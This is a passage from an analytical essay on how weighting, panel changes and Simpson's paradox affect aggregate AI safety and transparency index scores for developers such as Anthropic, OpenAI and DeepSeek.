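The number of outputs is much better in principle, since it is the natural denominator for a rate of harmful answers, but public counts cover only part of the market. One source is OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, an article by the asset manager Evli, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models' share there rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. Yet the article puts the revenue of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) at only around a billion dollars.

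A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. In the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the three leaders average 2.32. If Chinese models have 48% of the weight and the leaders have the rest, the combined figure is 1.56. If Chinese models have 3%, roughly their share of revenue, it is 2.27.

Neither share describes all use of AI. The investment firm Wing VC cautions in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that direct consumer traffic to products like ChatGPT is far larger than the traffic through OpenRouter. Z.ai and some other developers let anyone download their models, and nobody counts the outputs of copies that run on private machines.

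### The index scores with the best available sizes

The table lists the scores from the last two editions of the AI Safety Index alongside the user and revenue figures closest in date to each edition. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 for the Winter edition and on 3 June 2026 for the Summer edition. A dash means that no usable figure was found, though one may exist.

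| | Score, Winter 2025 | Score, Summer 2026 | Revenue, end of 2025 ($bn a year) | Revenue, July–August 2026 ($bn a year) | Users near Winter | Users near Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 9 | 65 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 21 | 40 | 700m weekly | 900m weekly |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | group only | group only | – | 900m monthly (weak source) |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | group only | group only | – | – |
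| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | under 1 | about 1 or less | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | group only | group only | – | – |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | under 1 | group only | – | 117m monthly |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | under 1 | about 1 or less | – | – |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.33 | under 1 | about 1 or less | – | – |
| Unweighted mean | 1.56 | 1.27 | | | | |

The revenue figures are run rates from You and Bye, dated about two months after each cut-off. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion combined at the start of 2026, and subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion leaves $21 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's filed accounts are broadly consistent with these figures, with annualized revenue of $8.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. You and Bye put every other dedicated model developer below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. The earlier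 user figure for ChatGPT is from August 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

### How far the average moves

The institute's experts grade companies against absolute standards, regardless of size, so weighting the scores by size doesn't count size twice. The next table shows the Summer 2026 scores under three sets of weights. The revenue row uses a figure of $1 billion each for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

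| Weight | Companies with data | Their unweighted mean | Their weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All nine | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Compute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 1.78 | 1.96 |
| American users | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| Revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 1.32 | 2.46 |

The combined figure ranges from 1.27 to 2.46, or from about a D+ to better than a C+. The weights cause only part of that difference, because each row covers a different set of companies. The average weighted by users is 0.93 points above the nine-company mean. Dropping the six companies without user data adds 1.04 points, and weighting the remaining three by users subtracts 0.11. In the revenue row, the change of companies adds only 0.05 points, and the weights add 1.14.

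Low-scoring companies often lack size data, so a weighted average of the companies that have it can look good for that reason alone. Publishing the unweighted mean of the same companies next to the weighted one makes this visible.

An error in the weights matters more when it shifts weight between developers whose scores are far apart. Moving a share δ of the weight from developer i to developer j changes the average by δ(xⱼ − xᵢ). Moving a tenth of the weight from OpenAI to Anthropic raises the average by only 0.04 points, whereas moving it from OpenAI to Mistral lowers it by 0.20. The difference in bookkeeping between the two leaders therefore hardly matters here. If Anthropic's revenue were a fifth lower, the revenue-weighted average would fall from 2.46 to 2.43.

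The same test works for the mix of weekly and monthly user counts. The unadjusted Summer user figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok give an average of 2.05. If monthly counts are 1.5 times as high as weekly ones, dividing the Gemini and Grok figures by 1.5 raises the average to 2.10. Adding Meta with a hypothetical billion users would lower the unadjusted average to 1.80, so leaving out Meta affects the result more than mixing weekly and monthly counts.

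Uncertainty in the compute estimates has a moderate effect on the average. If every company's compute were at the end of its 90% interval that lowers the average most, the average would be 1.79. If every company's were at the end that raises it most, the average would be 2.10. Either extreme is unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in ways that push the average in the same direction.

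### If harm doesn't grow in proportion to size

All these weighted averages assume that a company twice as large can do twice the harm. An analyst can relax this assumption by making each weight proportional to sᵢ^α, where sᵢ is the developer's size and α describes how fast harm grows with size. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary size weights, and setting it to 0 gives equal weights.

For the five companies in the revenue row, the average is 2.46 when α is 1 and 1.32 when α is 0. When α is 0.5, meaning that a company with four times the revenue can do twice the harm, the average is 2.16. Nobody has measured α for AI developers, and it surely differs between harms. The harm from privacy breaches probably grows almost in proportion to the number of users. The theft of a dangerous model could do as much damage whether the model had a thousand customers or a billion.

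### If one failure is enough

For a harm of that last type, the chance that it happens anywhere may matter more than an average across companies. As in the case for equal weights, if developer i has probability pᵢ of a catastrophic failure in a year and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose three of nine developers each have a 0.5% chance of failure, three have 2% and three have 5%. One of the safest three has 60% of users, and the other eight have 5% each.

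| | User-weighted average probability | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.40% | 20.5% |
| The largest developer, one of the safest, halves its risk | 1.25% | 20.3% |
| One of the riskiest developers halves its risk | 1.28% | 18.4% |

The two improvements are about equally valuable by the user-weighted average, but the second lowers the chance that at least one developer has a failure by about ten times as much. Even if the largest developer eliminated its risk, that chance would still be 20.1%.

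Cutting any developer's probability by one percentage point lowers P by roughly 0.8 points. This includes the safest developers, though they have very little risk left to cut.

Even an unweighted average of safety grades can hide which company's improvement would reduce risk more. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that each extra grade point divides a company's risk by three, and that all companies' models are equally capable. Mistral, at 0.33, would then be about 13 times as risky as Anthropic, at 2.66. A gain of 0.3 grade points at either company would raise the average equally and cut that company's risk by 28%, but the absolute cut would be about 13 times as large at Mistral.

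The assumption of independence is doubtful. Companies use similar training methods, and some share infrastructure. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX to use one of its data centres, so a break-in there could conceivably harm both. Without independence, P lies between the largest pᵢ and the sum of them all, or between 5% and 22.5% in the example. At the lower extreme, the safer developers fail only in years when a riskier one also fails, and improving the safest developer doesn't lower P.

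The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the probabilities. The formula helps show which improvements matter, but putting index grades into it and publishing the result as a forecast would be a mistake.

### The median, the minimum and the threshold count

Three other summaries need neither size data nor probabilities.

| | Winter 2025, 8 companies | Summer 2026, 9 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.15 | 0.88 |
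| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Companies at 2.0 (a C) or above | 3 | 3 |
| Companies at 1.0 (a D) or above | 7 | 4 |

The median is the middle company's score, so it is insensitive to extreme scores. It would still have been 0.88 in Summer 2026 if Anthropic had earned an A+ or Mistral had scored zero. That is a drawback when the extremes matter. The median can also change sharply when scores form two groups, as they do here, with no company between Meta's 1.32 and Google DeepMind's 2.01. If two of the five lowest companies had reached 2.0, the median would have risen from 0.88 to 2.0.

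An analyst with size data can calculate a weighted median, the score at which the running total of weights, starting from the lowest score, passes half of the combined weight. Across five companies, the median weighted by compute is Google DeepMind's score, 2.01. The median weighted by revenue is Anthropic's score, 2.66, and the other companies' scores don't affect it because Anthropic has more than half of the revenue.

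The minimum reflects only the worst company, even though it seems the natural choice when one failure is enough. In the example with nine developers, if one of the three riskiest halved its risk, the chance of a failure somewhere would fall by two percentage points, but the highest risk would remain 5%. The minimum is also very sensitive to grading errors, since the lowest of nine imprecise scores is likely to be too low.

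A count of the companies above a threshold is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't show how far each company is from the threshold. Three companies scored at least 2.0 in both editions, so that count stayed the same even though xAI lost 0.52 points, DeepSeek lost 0.55 and Meta gained 0.22. At a threshold of 1.0, the count fell from seven to four. Google DeepMind is so close to 2.0 that losing 0.02 points would have reduced the count at that threshold to two.

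A threshold is easier to defend if it marks a specific practice rather than a point on a scale. Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition have published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute asks the other four to publish one. This count doesn't depend on how anyone converts letter grades into numbers, but it treats Anthropic's framework, which the experts graded B-, the same as xAI's, which they graded D.

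## How a combined trend can reverse or hide what each developer does

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's score fell from 2.67 to 2.66 and OpenAI's fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Over about the same period, the revenue-weighted average of the two scores rose from 2.42 to 2.52. It rose because Anthropic has the higher score, and its share of the two companies' combined revenue grew from less than a third to nearly two thirds.

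This is an example of *Simpson's reversal*, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which the combined figure moves in the opposite direction to every developer's score. Let xᵢ and xᵢ′ be developer i's earlier and later scores, and let A and A′ be the earlier and later combined figures. A reversal means either that xᵢ′ < xᵢ for every developer while A′ > A, or that xᵢ′ > xᵢ for every developer while A′ < A.

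### Reversal, masking and disagreement

*Masking* happens when a combined figure barely changes because developers move in opposite directions. Between the same two editions, Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and Z.ai fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Their unweighted average went from 1.11 to 1.10, so anyone who saw only the average would think little had changed at either company.

Two weightings can also produce opposite trends, as equal weights and user weights did for the hypothetical developers Alpha and Beta. One developer's score had risen and the other's had fallen, so neither average reversed a trend that both developers shared.

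| | Individual developers | Combined figure | Possible with fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's reversal | All move the same way | Moves the other way | No |
| Masking | Move in opposite directions | Barely moves | Yes |
| Disagreement between weightings | Move in opposite directions | Rises with one set of weights, falls with another | Yes |

An analyst who suspects a reversal should first check whether each developer's metric rose or fell. If some rose and others fell, the average may be misleading, but the pattern isn't a Simpson's reversal.

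### Why a reversal needs changing weights

Suppose the panel contains the same developers at both dates and each developer keeps the same weight wᵢ. Then

A′ − A = Σ wᵢxᵢ′ − Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)

If every developer's score fell, every bracket is negative. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The sum is therefore negative, which means the combined figure fell too. The same argument with the signs reversed applies if every score rose. A reversal is therefore impossible with a fixed panel and fixed weights.

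An unweighted average of the same developers can't reverse a trend they all share, because every weight stays at 1/n. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the unweighted average fell from 2.49 to 2.47. A size-weighted average can reverse the trend because its weights change with the developers' sizes. Adding a developer can also cause a reversal, even in an unweighted average, because the new developer's weight rises from zero and the others' weights shrink.

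Pooled rates can reverse too. In this hypothetical example, two chatbots each cut their rate of dangerous answers by a tenth.

| | Conversations, first year | Dangerous answers per million | Conversations, second year | Dangerous answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer chatbot | 900 million | 2.0 | 900 million | 1.8 |
| Riskier chatbot | 100 million | 10.0 | 600 million | 9.0 |
| Both together | 1,000 million | 2.8 | 1,500 million | 4.7 |

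The pooled rate rises by two thirds because the riskier chatbot's share of conversations grows from 10% to 40%.

The scores limit how far a change in weights can move an average, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. If every score falls, the average can rise only if the highest later score is above the lowest earlier one, and by no more than the gap between them. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that gap is 2.66 − 2.31, or 0.35 grade points.

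### Anthropic and OpenAI

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion*, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* puts OpenAI's at $21.4 billion. Both figures date from about seven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the Winter edition.

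The evidence for the Summer edition runs to 3 June 2026, so second-quarter revenue is the best match. Anthropic's was $11.6 billion. OpenAI's comes to about $6.7 billion, based on first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*) and second-quarter growth of 18% (Business Today, *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* implies nearly the same amount.

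| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI's score | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $9bn a year | $11.6bn in the quarter |
| OpenAI's revenue | $21.4bn a year | $6.7bn in the quarter |
| Anthropic's weight | 29.6% | 63.3% |
| Revenue-weighted average | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Unweighted average | 2.49 | 2.47 |

A company's weight depends only on the ratio between the two revenues at the same date, so it doesn't matter that one column uses annual rates and the other uses quarterly revenue.

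The dates of the revenue figures affect the average slightly. Comparing Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in May with OpenAI's $40 billion in August gives Anthropic a weight of 54% and lowers the later average to 2.49. That comparison overstates OpenAI's share, because its revenue grew quickly over the summer. Using Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July gives a weight of 62% and returns the average to 2.52.

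If w is Anthropic's weight in the later period, the later average is 2.28 + 0.38w, which is higher than the earlier average whenever w is above about 36%. At that threshold, the average would have stayed the same even though both companies' scores fell. This would be as misleading about the companies as a reversal or masking, though it would be neither, since both companies moved in the same direction.

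Anthropic records cloud sales at full price, which inflates its weight in the average, but probably not by enough to change the result. If the earlier weight is right, the average would still have risen as long as Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $3.8 billion. The accounting method would have to be responsible for two thirds of the reported $11.6 billion to reverse that rise. OpenAI's figures come from leaks that Reuters could not verify, but they would also have to be very wrong to reverse it.

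The score falls of 0.01 and 0.03 in the example are too small to show that either company became less safe. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, which may have changed how much each indicator counted.

By a rough calculation, a few slightly lower grades could produce declines this small. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives Anthropic a B- instead of a B. The domain score falls by 0.3/4, or 0.075, and the overall score falls by a sixth of that, about 0.0125, which is more than Anthropic's whole decline. Two or three such changes would explain OpenAI's. For comparison, Anthropic gained 0.03 and OpenAI gained 0.21 between the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions.

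This case counts as a reversal only because of two score changes that may be noise, so it is useful for showing how a reversal can happen. The rise in the revenue-weighted average is much more certain, because the average would have risen even if both scores had stayed the same, by 0.12 instead of 0.10.

Differences in growth can produce this kind of drift for years. Epoch AI fitted trends to the two companies' revenue and found that Anthropic's was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's nearly triples every year. Starting from the weights at the end of 2025, this growth would add about 0.09 grade points to the revenue-weighted average in a year, even if neither company changed anything. The ratio actually quadrupled in about half a year.

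The weights have since stopped shifting. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, so Anthropic's weight was still 63%. If the scores stayed the same, the average would now be flat. Someone who read the earlier rise as improving safety might conclude that progress had stalled, even though the earlier rise came from a shift in customers and the companies' practices had hardly changed in either period.

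### The paradox before AI

Karl Pearson described a similar effect in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. Edward Simpson analysed it in a 1951 paper, and Colin Blyth named it Simpson's paradox in 1972. Blyth connected it to the sure-thing principle in decision theory, which holds that if you would prefer an option whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it without knowing which will be the case. The paradox seems to break that rule, because an option can look better in every group and worse overall.

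Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the best-known example. In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a difference too large to be due to chance. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) then looked at individual departments. The table shows the six largest.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
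|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 points lower. Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, about 51% of women would have got in.

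Men were admitted at a higher rate in departments C and E, so this isn't a strict Simpson's reversal. Across all 85 departments, Bickel and colleagues found four with a significant bias against women and six with a significant bias against men. After allowing for how selective each department was, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

The admissions table has the same structure as an industry average. Departments correspond to developers, men and women correspond to the two dates, and a department's share of applicants corresponds to a developer's weight. In both cases, the overall figure is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how people or money are distributed among the groups.

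### Which figures should guide a decision

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the separate or the combined figures are the right ones. We therefore can't conclude from Berkeley that the separate figures are always right. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) explains the paradox with a medical example that helps to show why. The percentages are success rates for two kidney stone treatments.

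| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Open surgery does better for both small and large stones but worse overall, because doctors tended to choose it for large stones, which are harder to treat. Since the size of a stone is settled before treatment, a patient should go by the separate figures for each size.

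Now suppose the same numbers describe two drugs, and the groups are patients whose blood pressure is low or high a week after taking the drug. One drug leaves 270 of its 350 patients in the low-pressure group, where most people recover, and the other leaves only 87 there. If the drugs caused that difference, the first one works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure would leave out this benefit, so we should use the combined figures to choose a drug, which changes the best treatment even though the table is the same.

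Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives two conditions for estimating the effect of a cause by comparing people within groups. The grouping must block every path that links the cause to the outcome but isn't part of the cause's effect, and the cause must not affect which group people are in. Stone size meets both conditions in the surgery example if doctors had no other reason to choose one treatment. Blood pressure measured after treatment fails the second.

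The same reasoning applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose a government had passed a safety law between the two editions and wanted to know whether the law had raised the two companies' average score, weighted by revenue. The answer would depend on why revenue moved towards Anthropic.

The law may have required public bodies and their suppliers to favour developers with better safety practices. The shift in revenue would then be one of the law's effects, so the combined figure should include it. The law would have raised the average by 0.10.

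Alternatively, customers may have moved for reasons unrelated to the law. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that this may have driven the surge in revenue. If so, customers would have moved even without the law, and the change in the combined figure would reflect the success of a coding product rather than the law. The separate scores, which fell slightly, would be better evidence of the law's effect.

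The law could also have caused the small changes in scores and only half of the change in weights. Its effect on the average would then be about +0.04, which neither the separate scores nor the published average shows. Pearl has said that in some models neither the combined nor the separate data are correct. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) objects that the literature contains no known example of this and asks whether it can arise in practice. A shift in market share that the law only partly caused seems a plausible example, though the one here is invented.

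*Simpson's Paradox* also objects that Pearl doesn't seem to have considered that both sets of figures could be correct, depending on the context. That objection fits industry averages well, because people use them to answer different questions. Readers need the separate scores to see whether Anthropic and OpenAI improved their practices, and the combined figure to see whether customers' money moved towards the company with the better score. Both questions are about what happened, and neither requires a theory of what caused it.

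Choosing what to do requires causal assumptions. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI should change its procedures should look at OpenAI's score, and a competitor's growth is irrelevant. An official deciding whether to steer public spending towards better-scoring companies has a reason to look at each company's weight in the combined score.

*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) also treats the paradox as primarily a problem about decisions. It proposes looking for a common cause, a third variable that explains the correlation between the other two, and notes that people often can't observe this variable directly. An analyst who uses this approach still needs knowledge from outside the table.

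The same paper holds that when there is no reversal, a decision-maker can work from the combined figures, because the detailed ones are either redundant or inconclusive. This may be true for a doctor choosing one treatment for everyone, but it is a poor guide for overseeing AI developers, because an overseer can treat each developer differently. If one company improves and another gets worse, the separate figures show where to act, even though no reversal has occurred.

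### How to detect masking

Masking needs no change in the weights, so holding them fixed doesn't prevent it. A simple test is to compare the change in the average with the average size of the individual changes. With fixed weights,

|A′ − A| ≤ Σ wᵢ|xᵢ′ − xᵢ|

where the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. The two sides are equal if all the developers with any weight move in the same direction. If the left side is much smaller than the right, developers' changes are cancelling out.

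For Meta and Z.ai, the unweighted average fell by only 0.01, although the average size of the two changes was 0.23, because the changes nearly cancelled out. The average hides much less when all eight companies that appear in both editions are included. Their unweighted average fell by 0.16, and the average size of the changes was 0.22. Only Meta improved, so the fall in the average is a fair guide to the direction of the other seven.

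A single developer's score can also hide changes, because it too is an average. Anthropic's overall score barely changed between the two editions, but its grade changed in all six domains.

| | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | B |
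| Information Sharing | A- | B+ |

The letter grades changed by about 0.4 points on average when converted into numbers, while the overall score changed by 0.01. The changed indicators and reviewers could have caused some of these differences. But a reader interested in how Anthropic tests its models would learn more from the drop in Risk Assessment than from the nearly unchanged overall score. OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment also fell from B to C+, and small gains in Current Harms and Existential Safety partly offset that drop.

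### Safety's share of published research

In *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (January 2026), Lennart Finke tried to measure how much of three developers' published research is about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts only in 2023.

Finke gave the title of each publication to Gemini-Flash-3, Google's language model, and asked for the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title with a probability of 51% counted the same as one with 99%. He then fitted a separate curve of connected straight lines for each company to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

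The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data, since people concerned with AI safety generally think Anthropic does the most for it. He suggested that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. He also warned that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the data are weak evidence about which company has the highest share.

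A combined trend could easily hide these movements. If someone pooled all 378 publications, Google DeepMind would have 62% of the weight, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI 16%. A 3.7-point rise at Google DeepMind would then cancel a 10-point fall at Anthropic. The next table uses invented safety shares that move in the directions Finke found, and assumes each company's share of the publications stays the same.

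| | Weight | Safety share, earlier | Safety share, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22.8% | 70% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 15.6% | 20% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 61.6% | 10% | 14% |
| Pooled rate | | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Unweighted average | | 33.3% | 32.7% |

The average size of the companies' changes, weighted as in the pooled rate, is 9.2 points, but the pooled rate changes by only 0.1 points. Weighting each company equally doesn't help much in this example, because the unweighted average falls by less than a point. Only the three separate trends show how each company's rate changed.

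The pooled trend would also mislead in 2023, when Google DeepMind's records begin. If each company spread its publications evenly over the years Finke covered and kept its earlier share from the table throughout, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a pooled safety share of 57% in 2022. Adding Google DeepMind would cut it to 21% in 2023. Even if all three companies had raised their safety shares by several points that year, the pooled share would have dropped sharply.

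Google DeepMind would have even more than 62% of the weight in the later years, because its 233 papers cover about three years, while the other companies' posts cover five and ten years. If each company had published at a steady rate, Google DeepMind would have about 77% of the weight from 2023 onwards, so a pooled trend for those years would mostly describe Google DeepMind.

### Problems with the underlying counts

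Even without pooling, a developer's trend can be unreliable if some of its publications are missing from the data. One commenter on Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had apparently missed. The commenter asked Claude to list posts that appeared only there. Claude named fifteen, including work on inoculation prompting and subliminal learning, and said there were many others.

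This objection could undermine the most surprising result. If Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in the latest year, 12 of them about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share from 40% to 60%, which might be enough to remove the downward trend. Finke agreed that he needed to make a second version that included the alignment blog. At the commenter's request, he also published the model's classifications so that others could check them.

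The commenter who had objected to counting Google DeepMind's science papers also argued that public data can't answer the question. In this view, the relevant measure is the share of research on the most advanced language models that is about safety, and companies publish little of their research on those models.

Finke asked whether filtering out research on other topics would be enough, or whether private data were necessary. He said he would have expected successful results to appear publicly after about six months. The commenter replied that private data were necessary, though many companies still publish commercially useful safety work. Finke acknowledged that he hadn't worked at one of these companies, and his six-month estimate seems optimistic for research that gives a company an advantage.

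The publications also differ in how much work they took. A paper in Google DeepMind's index may have taken a large team a year, while a blog post may describe a small experiment. Finke counted them equally, which he considered the biggest fault in his analysis. He suggested counting preprints (papers posted before peer review) instead, and perhaps weighting them by their number of authors. That would measure effort better, but it would still cover only what companies choose to publish.

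Changes in what companies publish can create a trend even when their research stays the same. Suppose a company produces 20 papers on safety and 80 on other subjects every year. If it publishes all of them one year and withholds half of the non-safety papers the next, its published safety share rises from 20% to 33%. This could explain some of the rise at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The opposite could have happened at Anthropic. Finke suggested that its safety research may have kept its share of the company's work while the people building products such as Claude Code published more.

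## How new entrants, departures and changed criteria move the average

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The rise and fall may partly reflect changes in the index rather than in how open companies were. The index covered 10 companies in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only six appear in all three editions. Its researchers also changed how they gathered information in 2024 and rewrote most of the criteria in 2025.

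The index's unweighted average can change a lot when companies join or leave the panel, even if no company changes what it discloses. Changes in market share can't affect it.

### Who stayed, who left and who joined

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 companies, and the 2025 edition (Wan and colleagues, 2025) scored 13. Nine companies appear in both.

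| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine that stayed | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry) | 85 | – | |
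| Aleph Alpha | about 75 | – | |
| Microsoft | about 62 | – | |
| Stability AI | 58 | – | |
| Adept | 33 | – | |
| Average of the five that left | 62.6 | – | |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | |
| xAI | – | 14 | |
| Average of the four that joined | – | 21.5 | |
| Average of all companies | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

The scores for Aleph Alpha and Microsoft are estimates from published averages and rankings. The two scores must add up to 137, and each estimate could be off by at most two points. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage but 46 and 31 elsewhere, and only the second pair fits their published average.

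The fall of 17.2 points breaks down into three steps.

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 scores | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that left | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Update the other nine to their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four that joined | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Departures and arrivals account for 11.1 points, nearly two thirds of the fall. The arrivals matter most because they scored so far below the companies already there. Adding k companies with an average of m to a panel of n companies with an average of x̄ changes the overall average by

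k/(n + k) × (m − x̄)

Here that is 4/13 × (21.5 − 49.2), or −8.5.

If all nine continuing companies had kept their 2024 scores, the average, which weights every company equally, would still have fallen to 44.9. Even if each of them had gained 18 points, it would have fallen slightly, to 57.4, which would have been a Simpson's reversal for the continuing companies.

The researchers had good reasons for changing the panel. DeepSeek and Alibaba had become leading developers, and xAI was at the technical frontier. Microsoft declined to take part, Stability AI didn't reply, and Aleph Alpha had changed its business model. A 2025 average that left out DeepSeek would describe that year's industry poorly. But it is a mistake to subtract one year's average from another's and treat the difference as a change in behaviour.

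New entrants may often score lower than companies that have been assessed before, because those companies know what the assessment rewards. Bommasani and colleagues describe two audits of face recognition systems that looked for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. By the second audit, the three companies from the first had narrowed their gaps considerably. Two companies added in the second audit had gaps about as large as those three had in the first.

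### Comparing the same companies

A *matched panel* contains only the developers scored at both dates, so arrivals and departures can't affect its average. On the transparency index, the average fell by 6.1 points for the matched panel, compared with 17.2 points for all scored developers.

But 6.1 is a poor summary of how the nine companies' scores changed. Seven of them scored lower, and their median score dropped from 55 to 41. IBM's gain alone raised the matched average by 3.4 points. The average size of the nine changes, ignoring direction, was 16.6 points, so large gains and losses were cancelling out.

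The companies' business models explain some of this. Wan and colleagues class IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon as selling mainly to other businesses. Those four gained an average of 9 points, while the other five lost an average of 18.

The result also depends on which companies count as matched.

| Companies compared | Number | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored | 14, then 13 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
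| Scored in 2024 and 2025 | 9 | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Scored in all three editions | 6 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
| Wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | 7 | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The average score fell further for the six companies with three years of scores (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) than for the nine, because the six exclude IBM and Writer. Those two were the only companies that improved, and they first appeared in 2024. Requiring a longer history therefore makes the panel smaller and less representative.

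Those six companies averaged 35.8 in 2023, gained 18 points in 2024, and had kept about 7 of those points by 2025. Their average therefore does not quite match the claim by Wan and colleagues that scores have gone back to their 2023 level. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of the remaining gain, and the other four companies scored lower on average in 2025 than in 2023.

### The matched panel weighted by users

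Weighting the matched panel by users makes the decline steeper. Google, OpenAI and Meta, which run very large consumer products, fell by 16.3 points on average. The other six fell by only 1.0. If the three large companies together have a share W of the users, and the weights are equal within each group, the change in the average is about

−1.0 − 15.3W

With equal weights for all nine companies, W is 1/3 and the change is −6.1. If W were 0.9, which is hypothetical but plausible, the change would be −14.8.

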